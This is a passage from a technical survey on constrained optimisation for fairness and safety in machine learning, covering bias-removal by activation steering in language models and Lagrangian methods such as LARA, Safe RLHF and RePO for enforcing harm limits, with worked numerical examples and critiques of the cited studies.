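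A solver estimates the gap from a sample of people, so its estimates contain errors even during training. The average squared gap over many small batches equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the batch estimates. If a batch of 32 contains 22 men and 10 women, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, that variance is 0.09/22 + 0.09/10 ≈ 0.013. A model with no true gap would therefore appear to use most of a budget of 0.015. Rivas and Frank calculate λ from the whole training set, where this error is tiny, but they update the weights from batches of 32. Those updates may therefore push the groups' scores closer together than the budget requires, which would reduce accuracy.

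After training, the limit may fail on people the solver has never seen. Boero and colleagues bound the damage. Let ζ be the largest error that the sample causes in any loss or constraint, for any model the solver might choose. Then, with high probability, the violation on new people is at most ζ, and the loss differs from the best achievable by at most

(2 + Λ)ζ + Amζ²,

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers, A is the penalty weight and m is the number of constraints. With ζ = 0.01, Λ = 3, A = 10 and one constraint, the difference is at most 0.051. An expensive constraint makes the bound looser because its multiplier magnifies any error in measuring it. For a flexible model, ζ can also be large, because among so many possible models, some will fit the sample by chance.

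Small groups make this worse. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports an experiment on Adult with a constraint for black people. One solver's model violated the constraint much less than an unconstrained model did on the training and validation data, but no less on the test data. The constraint depended on 345 positive examples in training and 42 in validation. With 42 examples, a true-positive rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so a model can pass a validation check largely by luck. In another task, which had 16 regional constraints, the largest violations were at most 0.095 on the training data but 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data.

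Cotter and colleagues reduce the problem by learning the weights from the training set and adjusting the multipliers in response to violations on a separate validation set. A flexible model can fit the peculiarities of the records that determine its weights, but it has much less opportunity to fit records that influence only a few multipliers. They proved that the violation on new people then depends on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, not on the model's complexity. In their experiments, the constraints held better on new data, although the validation set still has to contain enough people from every group.

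The idea comes from Woodworth and colleagues, who trained a complex model on one dataset and then fitted a simple correction for equalized odds on another. This second step, called post-processing, estimates only a few numbers, such as a cut-off for each group, so a moderate amount of new data is enough even if the underlying model has millions of weights.

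## Language models: removing one bias and measuring the others

Group-specific cut-offs require a score and a known group for each person. A language model produces text instead, and a request may reveal someone's race or sex only through a name or a pronoun. An operator can reduce bias in a trained language model by shifting its activations, a method called *activation steering*. Those activations also carry information about the rest of the text, so an edit meant to reduce gender bias may also change how the model treats religion and professions, or affect its general language ability.

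### Finding a bias direction and removing it

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, started from pairs of short phrases that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as "He is" and "She is". For each phrase, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over all the words, which gives one list of numbers. Subtracting one phrase's list from the other's leaves mostly the difference due to gender. They then combined the differences from several pairs into a single direction v of length 1, using principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main direction in a set of such lists.

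To remove the bias, the operator subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along v:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v.

The product h · v multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which measures how far h extends in the direction v. A strength α of 1 completely removes the part of h in that direction.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, (5, 5) for "He is" and (2, 1) for "She is". The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8).

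| | "He is" | "She is" |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Extent along v | 7 | 2 |
| After subtracting that part | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| After moving it to the midpoint, 4.5 | (3.5, 3) | (3.5, 3) |

Either edit makes the two activations identical, so they have the same effect on later layers. Subtraction moves both far from their original values, while the midpoint edit puts them halfway between those values, in a region the model already uses.

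Subtraction can also have side effects. In the example, it changes the first number from 5 to 0.8 in one text and from 2 to 0.8 in the other, which alters the information about professions if later layers take it from that number. In general, a quantity that the model represents along another direction w changes by (w · v)(h · v). This change is zero for every text only if w and v are at right angles. If a model learned about gender and professions from the same sentences, their directions may well overlap.

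### Editing weights or changing the prompt

Chand and colleagues compared two versions of this subtraction with two other methods. One version edited only the next-to-last layer, and the other edited the last five.

The third method, BiasEdit, changes weights permanently. Small auxiliary networks learn an update to part of the model, using two losses. The first penalizes differences between the probabilities the model gives to a stereotype and its opposite, and the second penalizes changes to its predictions for neutral sentences. The second loss serves the same purpose as the anchor in the place-recognition study.

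The fourth method puts an instruction before the text, asking the model to avoid a particular bias and giving examples of neutral statements.

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed another kind of edit, which does not assume that a bias lies along one direction. They ask the model to complete sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is", find the neurons in the last layer that contribute most to a lopsided answer, and fix those neurons at a constant value. They report less bias and little loss of performance on three models.

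### Scoring coherence and stereotypes

Chand and colleagues used StereoSet, a test that gives a model an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", one continuation is that he doesn't speak English, another is that he went to college and teaches, and the third is about dogs' tails. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each.

- The *coherence score* is the percentage of items in which the model gives at least one of the two relevant continuations a higher probability than the unrelated one.
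- The *stereotype score* is the percentage in which it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the opposite. The ideal is 50.
- The *combined score* is coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype)/50.

Suppose a model has a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 62. Its combined score is 90 × 38/50 = 68.4. An edit makes the model less biased by lowering the stereotype score to 57, but it also lowers coherence to 78, so the combined score falls to 78 × 43/50 = 67.1.

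The combined score works like a fixed penalty weight. At the starting point in this example, one point of stereotype is worth about 2.4 points of coherence, whether or not an operator would accept that exchange. It also makes weak models look good. Two of the three continuations are relevant, so a model that ranked them at random would have a coherence score of about 67 and a stereotype score of 50. Its combined score would be 67, almost the same as in the example. (Chand and colleagues give 50 for a random model, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

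### What happened to the targeted bias and the others

The researchers applied the four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, profession, race and religion bias one at a time. After each of the 160 edits, they measured all four biases on 2,123 test items.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the edits. For untargeted biases, the combined score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements. Some side effects were beneficial, but harm was too common to safely assume that an edit would cause none.

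On average, targeting profession bias lowered the combined score for profession by 3.16 points. Targeting race bias lowered the score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. Both drops for profession were statistically significant, but the reported test implies that the true drops could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 6 points. With 16 combinations of targeted and measured bias, about one might also appear significant by chance.

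The methods differed greatly in how often they lowered the stereotype score for the bias they targeted.

| Method | Share of 40 edits that lowered the stereotype score |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Subtraction in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Subtraction in one layer | 35.0% |

An edit with no systematic effect would lower the score about half the time, or less often if it sometimes changed nothing. Only BiasEdit clearly did better. It had two advantages: its auxiliary networks trained on StereoSet examples, and its objective was close to the stereotype score. Its results also varied the most. In one case, an edit aimed at one bias greatly reduced another but lowered coherence by more than 20%. Counting every reduction as a success can also overstate how well the edits worked, because a fall from 52 to 40 moves the model further from the ideal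 score of 50.

The weak results for subtraction may be partly due to how the researchers did it. They describe calculating the direction from the final layer and subtracting it in earlier layers, where gender or race may lie along a different direction. Subtracting the wrong direction would barely change the bias and could still damage other information.

Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. The average stereotype score rose in three models, Gemma-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-3B. The last two had been fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a similar problem in fine-tuned models, where steering against social bias mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. In models that had only been pretrained, steering did suppress stereotypes.

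### How far these results apply

StereoSet is a weak basis for precise conclusions. Only 78 of the items concern religion, so a different answer on one item changes the score by 1.3 points. This may be why religion showed both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful side effects. Critics have also found spelling and grammar errors in the items, and stereotypes that are unclear or harmless. The test compares the probabilities of prepared sentences, whereas an operator usually cares more about what a model writes or decides. The ten models are also small and old by current standards. Side effects may be smaller in larger models if those models keep concepts more separate.

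Other experiments found milder or even helpful side effects. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) targeted only gender and race bias in BERT and two related models, all small and of an older type. Scores also improved for untargeted categories such as nationality, religion and physical appearance. On a test where 50 is ideal, BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9. The smallest model's score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which indicates a mild preference for the opposite of the stereotypes.

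*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the improvement in bias with the typical size of the changes in other behaviour, such as truthfulness and reasoning. The improvement in bias was larger in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, and almost nine times as large in the best combination. But bias never improved by as much as 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on the tests. Siu and colleagues searched for the best layer for each edit, whereas Chand and colleagues fixed the layers in advance.

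Steering has also reduced a bias that concerns dialect rather than named groups. Language models tend to continue a text in African American English with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared steering with prompting and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Steering reduced the bias most on all six models and largely preserved fluency. On one measure, it lowered the bias by 7% to 21%, against 3% to 10% for LoRA, so most of the bias remained.

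### When internal bias falls and output bias rises

An edit can remove a group difference from a model's activations without removing it from the model's answers. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models that recommend films, books and games. They gave each model pairs of prompts containing instructions and a list of a user's favourites. The prompts in each pair differed only in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

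The *internal* measure is the difference in direction between the model's activations for the two prompts, averaged over four depths, with more weight on depths where the group is easier to detect. The *output* measure compares the two lists of ten recommendations, giving more weight to items near the top. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The researchers then subtracted the gender direction in the five layers where the average activations for women and men differed most.

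| Model and recommendations | Internal measure | Output measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.00014 | 0.36 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.38 → 0.59 |

For Qwen3-32B, the internal measure fell 7.8-fold while the output measure rose by 113%. An operator who checked only the activations would have called the edit a success, although the recommendations for women and men with the same tastes now differed much more. Lu and colleagues measured the effect of steering only in these three cases. The paper's figures for three other cases, and for the benefit of better prompts, are estimates.

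The fall in the internal measure is not surprising, because the edit removes much of what it measures. The rise in the output measure has at least two possible explanations. First, the edit acted in only five layers, and only while the model processed the prompt, so information about gender could still reach the answer by other routes. Second, the edit may have made the recommendations less stable in general, so that any small difference between two prompts, even one unrelated to gender, could change the first title and then the rest of the list. Removing a random direction instead, or changing an irrelevant word in the prompt, would help to separate these explanations.

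The two measures were only weakly related even without steering. The average rank correlation between them across users was between 0.04 and 0.22 for every combination of dataset and attribute. Some users received similar lists despite a large internal difference, and others received very different lists despite a small one.

The internal measure also depends heavily on where in the prompt it is taken. For one model, the gender difference was 0.04 at the words that state the user's gender, 0.007 at the end of the prompt and 0.00005 averaged over the whole prompt. A low value is therefore poor evidence of fairness unless the model's outputs also show little bias.

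### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got much better results from a similar edit. They gave models real IT résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (female or male). They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups for the same résumés.

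Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, this kept the bias near zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details about the employer, such as its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described a job at Meta. When models explained their decisions, they never mentioned race or gender, so reading the explanations would not have exposed the bias.

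The researchers edited the activations of four models with public weights. In every layer, they found the race and gender directions from each group's average activations, after adjusting for how much each activation value normally varies. They then applied the midpoint edit at every word in every layer. The remaining bias was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 points.

The directions came from a separate set of invented decision scenarios, so the edit had not merely adapted to these résumés. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university. Removing names from the résumés would not have hidden that clue.

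The table shows the effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the average interview rate in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

General ability hardly changed in two models but fell by 3.7 points in the smallest. In early trials, subtracting the directions completely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large. The midpoint edit avoided this problem.

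Correcting bias can explain only part of the rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, though Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause of such changes. With two groups of equal size, closing a 12-point gap by interviewing more of the less favoured group raises the average by only 6 points. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made this model more lenient.

Mistral's average acceptance rate fell by 6.8 points. Its racial gap had been as wide as 11 points, so the edit probably closed the gap by rejecting more Black candidates rather than accepting more white ones. That would be levelling down unless the employer has a fixed number of interviews to fill.

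### Why the hiring edit worked better

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the results, and no experiment has tested them separately.

- **The edit.** Karvonen and Marks calculated a new direction for each layer, edited all the layers and moved activations to a midpoint. The other two studies subtracted directions completely, in one to five layers.
- **The models.** The hiring models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with at most 7 billion in the StereoSet experiments. Size cannot explain the recommender results, where the largest rise in the output measure was in a model with 32 billion.
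- **The output.** A small disturbance rarely changes a yes/no decision unless the candidate is close to the borderline. It can easily change a list of ten titles.
- **The kind of bias.** The hiring edit only had to hide who the candidate was. A stereotype is a learned association between a group and a trait, and Karvonen and Marks did not try to remove such associations.

The hiring study also doesn't rule out the side effects that Chand and colleagues found. It measured bias by race and gender, which the edit targeted, but not by age, disability or religion. An employer could use the edit with some confidence for the two biases tested, but would still have to measure the others.

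### Setting a limit on side effects

An operator can treat the strength of the edit as the quantity to optimise:

minimise the targeted bias, subject to general accuracy and every other measured bias staying within their budgets.

*DSO* (2025) applied part of this idea to models that answer questions about images. For its moderate setting, the researchers chose a strength that kept accuracy on a general test within one standard error of the original. This limits the loss of ability but not the effect on other biases, each of which needs its own test and its own limit on acceptable change.

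The right steering strength has to be found separately for each model and bias. *CogBias* (2026) steered a large Llama model and a large Qwen model against errors of judgement rather than social prejudice. Llama's average score on general tests fell by less than 1 point with each of the four steering directions. Qwen's fell by a similar amount with two of them but by 11 and 19 points with the others, and its score on one medical test fell by 50 points.

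Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) used constrained optimisation to remove much of this effect.

### Tests on commercial and newer models

The most direct evidence on closed commercial models is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several generations old. The researchers strengthened or weakened 29 *features*, directions in the model's activations that an automatic method had found and matched to topics. General ability changed little within a moderate range of strengths but fell sharply beyond it.

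Side effects appeared even within the moderate range. Strengthening a feature associated with discussions of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. But a feature associated with neutrality and another associated with multiple perspectives each reduced all nine kinds of bias in the test, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy. A direction that represents general even-handedness may therefore be a better target than one that represents a single difference between groups.

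*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) measured hiring bias, without steering, in 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Nine later models favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, also showed no significant gender gap. But the prompts gave only basic facts about each job, and Karvonen and Marks found that bias can reappear when a prompt describes the employer.

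Because of this reversal, a fixed correction in favour of Black candidates that offsets the 2023 model's bias would widen the gap in many later models. The midpoint edit doesn't depend on which group a model favours, but an operator still has to calculate new directions and repeat the tests for each new model.

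## Language models: enforcing a safety limit without changing the weights

An operator can have an unchanged language model write several complete replies and choose which one to pass on, instead of steering the model's activations. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) treated this choice as a constrained optimisation problem in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method, LARA, looks for the most helpful replies subject to a limit on expected harm.

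### Reward, cost and the penalty for straying

LARA relies on two scoring models. The *reward model* gives each reply a score r for helpfulness. People compare pairs of replies, and training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A two-point lead means that 88% of people would prefer the first reply. The *cost model* learns a harmfulness score c in the same way, from judgements of which reply is more harmful.

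Scoring models make mistakes, and a strict search for high scores tends to find the replies they overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for straying from the original model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability/original probability) over the replies that the adjusted model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. With a weight β on the penalty and a cost limit τ, the problem is to

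maximise average r − β × KL, subject to average c ≤ τ.

### Deriving the solution

For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, the reward r becomes r − λc. Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the original probability of reply y and q(y) the new one. The best q maximises

Σ q(y) [r − λc − β log(q(y)/p(y))].

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the optimum no gain can come from shifting a little probability from one reply to another. This requires r − λc − β log(q/p) to be the same for every reply, which gives

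q(y) = p(y) × exp((r − λc)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A small β lets the scores dominate, and a large β keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones.

Only λ remains to be found. Putting the solution back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of one variable,

g(λ) = β × (average of log Z over prompts) + λτ,

and the right λ is the non-negative value that minimises it. The slope of g is τ minus the expected cost at that λ. Its second derivative is the average variance of the cost among replies to the same prompt, divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex, and raising λ never raises the expected cost. Bisection can therefore find λ quickly.

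Suppose β is 1 and the model has two equally likely replies. Reply A has reward 2 and cost 1, and reply B has reward 1 and cost 0. The odds of A against B are then e^(1 − λ). A limit of 0.25 on the average cost requires odds of 1 to 3, so λ = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10.

| Rule | Share of A | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73% | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| Average cost at most 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
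| Every reply's cost at most 0.25 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Loosening the limit to 0.26 raises the objective by about 0.021, or λ × 0.01. Slightly less than half of that is extra reward. The rest comes from a smaller KL penalty, since A's share moves back towards its original 50%.

The second rule in the table still gives a quarter of users reply A, which costs four times the limit.

### Choosing the best of 20 replies

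Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small models that they fine-tuned to follow instructions and then froze. To set λ, they generated 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts. They calculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the range as a safety margin. For each new request, the model writes 20 replies, and the operator returns the one with the highest r − λc.

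The table shows what happened with Llama as the limit tightened.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

LARA can only choose among replies that the frozen model already writes, so λ rose steeply as the limit tightened. No choice of replies brought the average cost down to −5. The cost scores have no absolute meaning, because comparisons determine only the differences between them, so the researchers set separate limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen.

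The paper treats best-of-20 selection as a direct use of the formula, but the formula gives every reply some probability, whereas best-of-20 always returns the highest-scoring of the 20 replies. In the two-reply example with λ = 2.10, A's net score is −0.10 and B's is 1, so best-of-20 would return B almost every time and meet the limit by a much wider margin than necessary. Real models write many different replies with a range of scores, which reduces the difference. In the Llama test, the average cost stayed within 0.14 of every binding limit.

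On 1,024 test prompts, with separate reward and cost models scoring the replies, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the weights. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 on Llama made replies less helpful and only slightly less harmful. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of constraint, did better than LARA.

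When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies instead, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues note that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so it may not separate the two qualities well. That is plausible, but the evidence that the calibrated λ helps still comes from scoring models of the same general kind as those that selected the replies.

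### Where the guarantee stops

The derivation applies to whole replies. Some methods instead adjust the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, which avoids generating 20 replies. An exact version would have to average over every possible continuation of the unfinished text, which is not feasible, so LARA's λ is then only a reasonable setting, with no guarantee about the average cost. In the tests, the scoring models rated replies from all three token-level methods as less helpful than those from the unadjusted Llama model. The strongest of the three, CD-Q, trains a network to predict the final score of an unfinished reply. Another, ARGS, scores fragments with a reward model meant for complete replies.

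Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated λ approaches the best value as the numbers of calibration prompts and replies grow, but their error bound is too loose to be useful numerically. For example, if all rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and λ is at most 1, then with 20 replies per prompt the bound allows an error of about 345 in the expected cost, even though two costs can differ by at most 2.

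Even a perfectly chosen λ keeps the average cost within the limit only for prompts like those in the calibration set. If users send more dangerous requests, the average can exceed the limit, much as the budget for place recognition failed in new cities.

### Average limits and costly single replies

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this for all possible replies, so they compromised by limiting the expected (average) cost, with an adjustable safety margin.

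Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". If one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit of 0 even though the second reply is unsafe. Their method, RePO, penalises the average of max(c, 0), where c is a reply's cost, so a very safe reply cannot offset an unsafe one. In this example that average is 2.5, and it reaches zero only when no reply is over the limit.

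The table compares the two methods after fine-tuning. The change in reward is relative to the starting model.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Replies within the limit | Replies GPT-4 judged safe | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
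| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Nearly a tenth of the replies from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca exceeded the limit, though the average was far below it. RePO reduced this share but did not eliminate it. GPT-4 also rated RePO as safer, but its percentages are not directly comparable with the cost model's because it judged mostly different prompts.

Other researchers limit the cost of the worst cases, rather than the average cost or the cost of every reply. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measures the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes in simulated navigation and locomotion, and reports that some policies meet an average limit even though a few episodes far exceed it. In the two-reply example, the worst 10% of replies have an average cost of 1, four times the overall average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution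 of costs with the original model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets its safety constraint.

A simpler option for a frozen model is to discard every candidate reply above the limit, return the most helpful of the rest, and refuse if none remain. This enforces the limit on each reply, but only as the cost model measures it.

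### Fine-tuning under the same constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to get high scores from a reward model. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that they didn't have to decide how much harm to accept for a useful answer. A refusal to explain how to become a serial killer, for example, ranks low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness.

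Annotators also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. The cost model trains on these labels as well as the comparisons, so that a cost of zero separates safe replies from unsafe ones. Fine-tuning then alternates between updating the language model to raise r − λc and updating λ according to the average cost. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, and from the second round on they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

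The fine-tuned model writes one reply per request instead of 20, but it needs more training whenever the limit changes, whereas LARA needs only a new λ.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models that need training from three to two. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which reads the solution formula backwards. If a model has the best probabilities for some reward, then

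r = β log(new probability/original probability) + a constant for each prompt.

In the two-reply example without a limit, the new probabilities are 73% and 27%. The difference between their logarithms is 1, exactly the difference in reward. A model trained on helpfulness comparisons can therefore take the place of a reward model. Du and colleagues use such a model to supply r, and then train a second one on harmfulness comparisons, with the cost written as

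c = (1/λ) × [r − β log(new probability/original probability)] + a constant.

Their models outperformed all the alternatives on one of two test sets. Safe RLHF's released model did better on the other but needed much more memory to train. Their proof covers a procedure that updates λ repeatedly and then picks one of the resulting models at random, but in most of the experiments they fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Updating λ with an existing cost model took less than an hour of extra training and improved the results substantially.

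### Is an adjustable multiplier necessary?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply only to an average over the training run, and nobody can usefully average the weights of a large model. They propose a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit).

The new penalty differs from the fixed penalties that Ramirez and colleagues criticised, which continue to affect a model after it has met its limit. In the two-reply example, an ordinary penalty with weight 3 reduces A's share to 12%, below the permitted 25%. The new penalty gives exactly 25% for any weight of 2.10 or more. With a weight of 1, however, A's share is 50%, so the operator still needs a weight at least as large as the unknown multiplier.

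Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty weight λ keeps any violation of the safety limit small. A model that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so the best penalised model can break it only if the extra reward is at least λ times the violation. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the violation is at most R/λ. The paper states this bound for rewards between −R and R, but that range would require twice the weight. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R, and their limit also applies only to the average.

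Pandit and colleagues also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model. When annotators compare two safe replies, training raises the cost of the slightly less safe one, and enough comparisons can push it above zero, which marks the reply as unsafe. Comparisons also outnumber safety labels, since ten replies yield 45 comparisons but only ten labels. The cost model also reacted to particular words, rating as unsafe a reply that advised calling a locksmith instead of picking a lock. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on safety labels alone. Human evaluators preferred the final language model in about 60% of comparisons, but because the cost model and the penalty both changed, this doesn't show how much the fixed penalty helped.

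In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) keep the multiplier but accept that plain multiplier updates can fail. For example, suppose one player chooses x to raise the product xy and another chooses y to lower it, so the solution is x = y = 0. If each step adds 0.1y to x and subtracts 0.1x from y, the pair circles the solution and drifts outwards. After 100 steps, it is 64% further away than at the start.

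Their "optimistic" method predicts the next model and multiplier, then uses those predictions to make the update, which damps the circling. They prove that the final model converges to the exact solution if training can set the probability of every reply freely, which answers the objection about averaging in theory. For a neural network, they prove only that it comes close, with a remaining error that depends on the data and on what the network can represent. LARA avoids the circling because it calculates λ from saved replies while the language model stays fixed.

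### The alignment tax and its reverse

The *alignment tax* is the loss of general ability after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a set of general tests before that training minus the score afterwards. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, had lost ground on several public tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in reduced the loss. That year, Anthropic found a tax in its smaller models but improvements in its larger ones.

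The evidence is still mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data during a model's original training only marginally affected general ability. RePO's results also show that a safety limit need not lower the reward. LARA leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can remove the limit at any time, but the same λ applies to harmless requests. Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether the replies LARA selects are worse at tasks such as mathematics.

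Training a model to reason can also weaken its safety. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models, which use the same weights whether or not they write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Harmful replies, reasoning off → on | Mathematics accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 8.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 15.0% → 43.1% |
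| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 11.7% → 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 41.7% → 42.1% |

In the last model, harmful replies almost doubled while performance in mathematics barely improved. An operator who calibrates λ with reasoning off would therefore need to recalibrate it before turning reasoning on.

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on school mathematics problems with written solutions, which raised the share of harmful replies by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on the same problems with answers that only copied earlier text barely changed the share, so exposure to mathematical language was not the cause. The style of reasoning mattered more than its length. Harmful replies increased in all eight models when the solutions took shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation for a first guess, but decreased in five of them when the researchers removed these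 shortcuts.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found the same direction of change in Qwen3 models of four sizes, although the increase in the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance. They then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for reasoning. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores their replies, and moves the weights towards the better copies, while an anchor pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They compared ESPG with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

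| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| ESPG without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG lost one correct answer out of 200, while GRPO lost ten and made the model no safer. The loss of accuracy therefore depended heavily on the training method, though the two methods also used different amounts of data. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same AI judge supplied both the training scores and the final safety ratings. The researchers did not measure whether the safer model had begun to refuse harmless requests.
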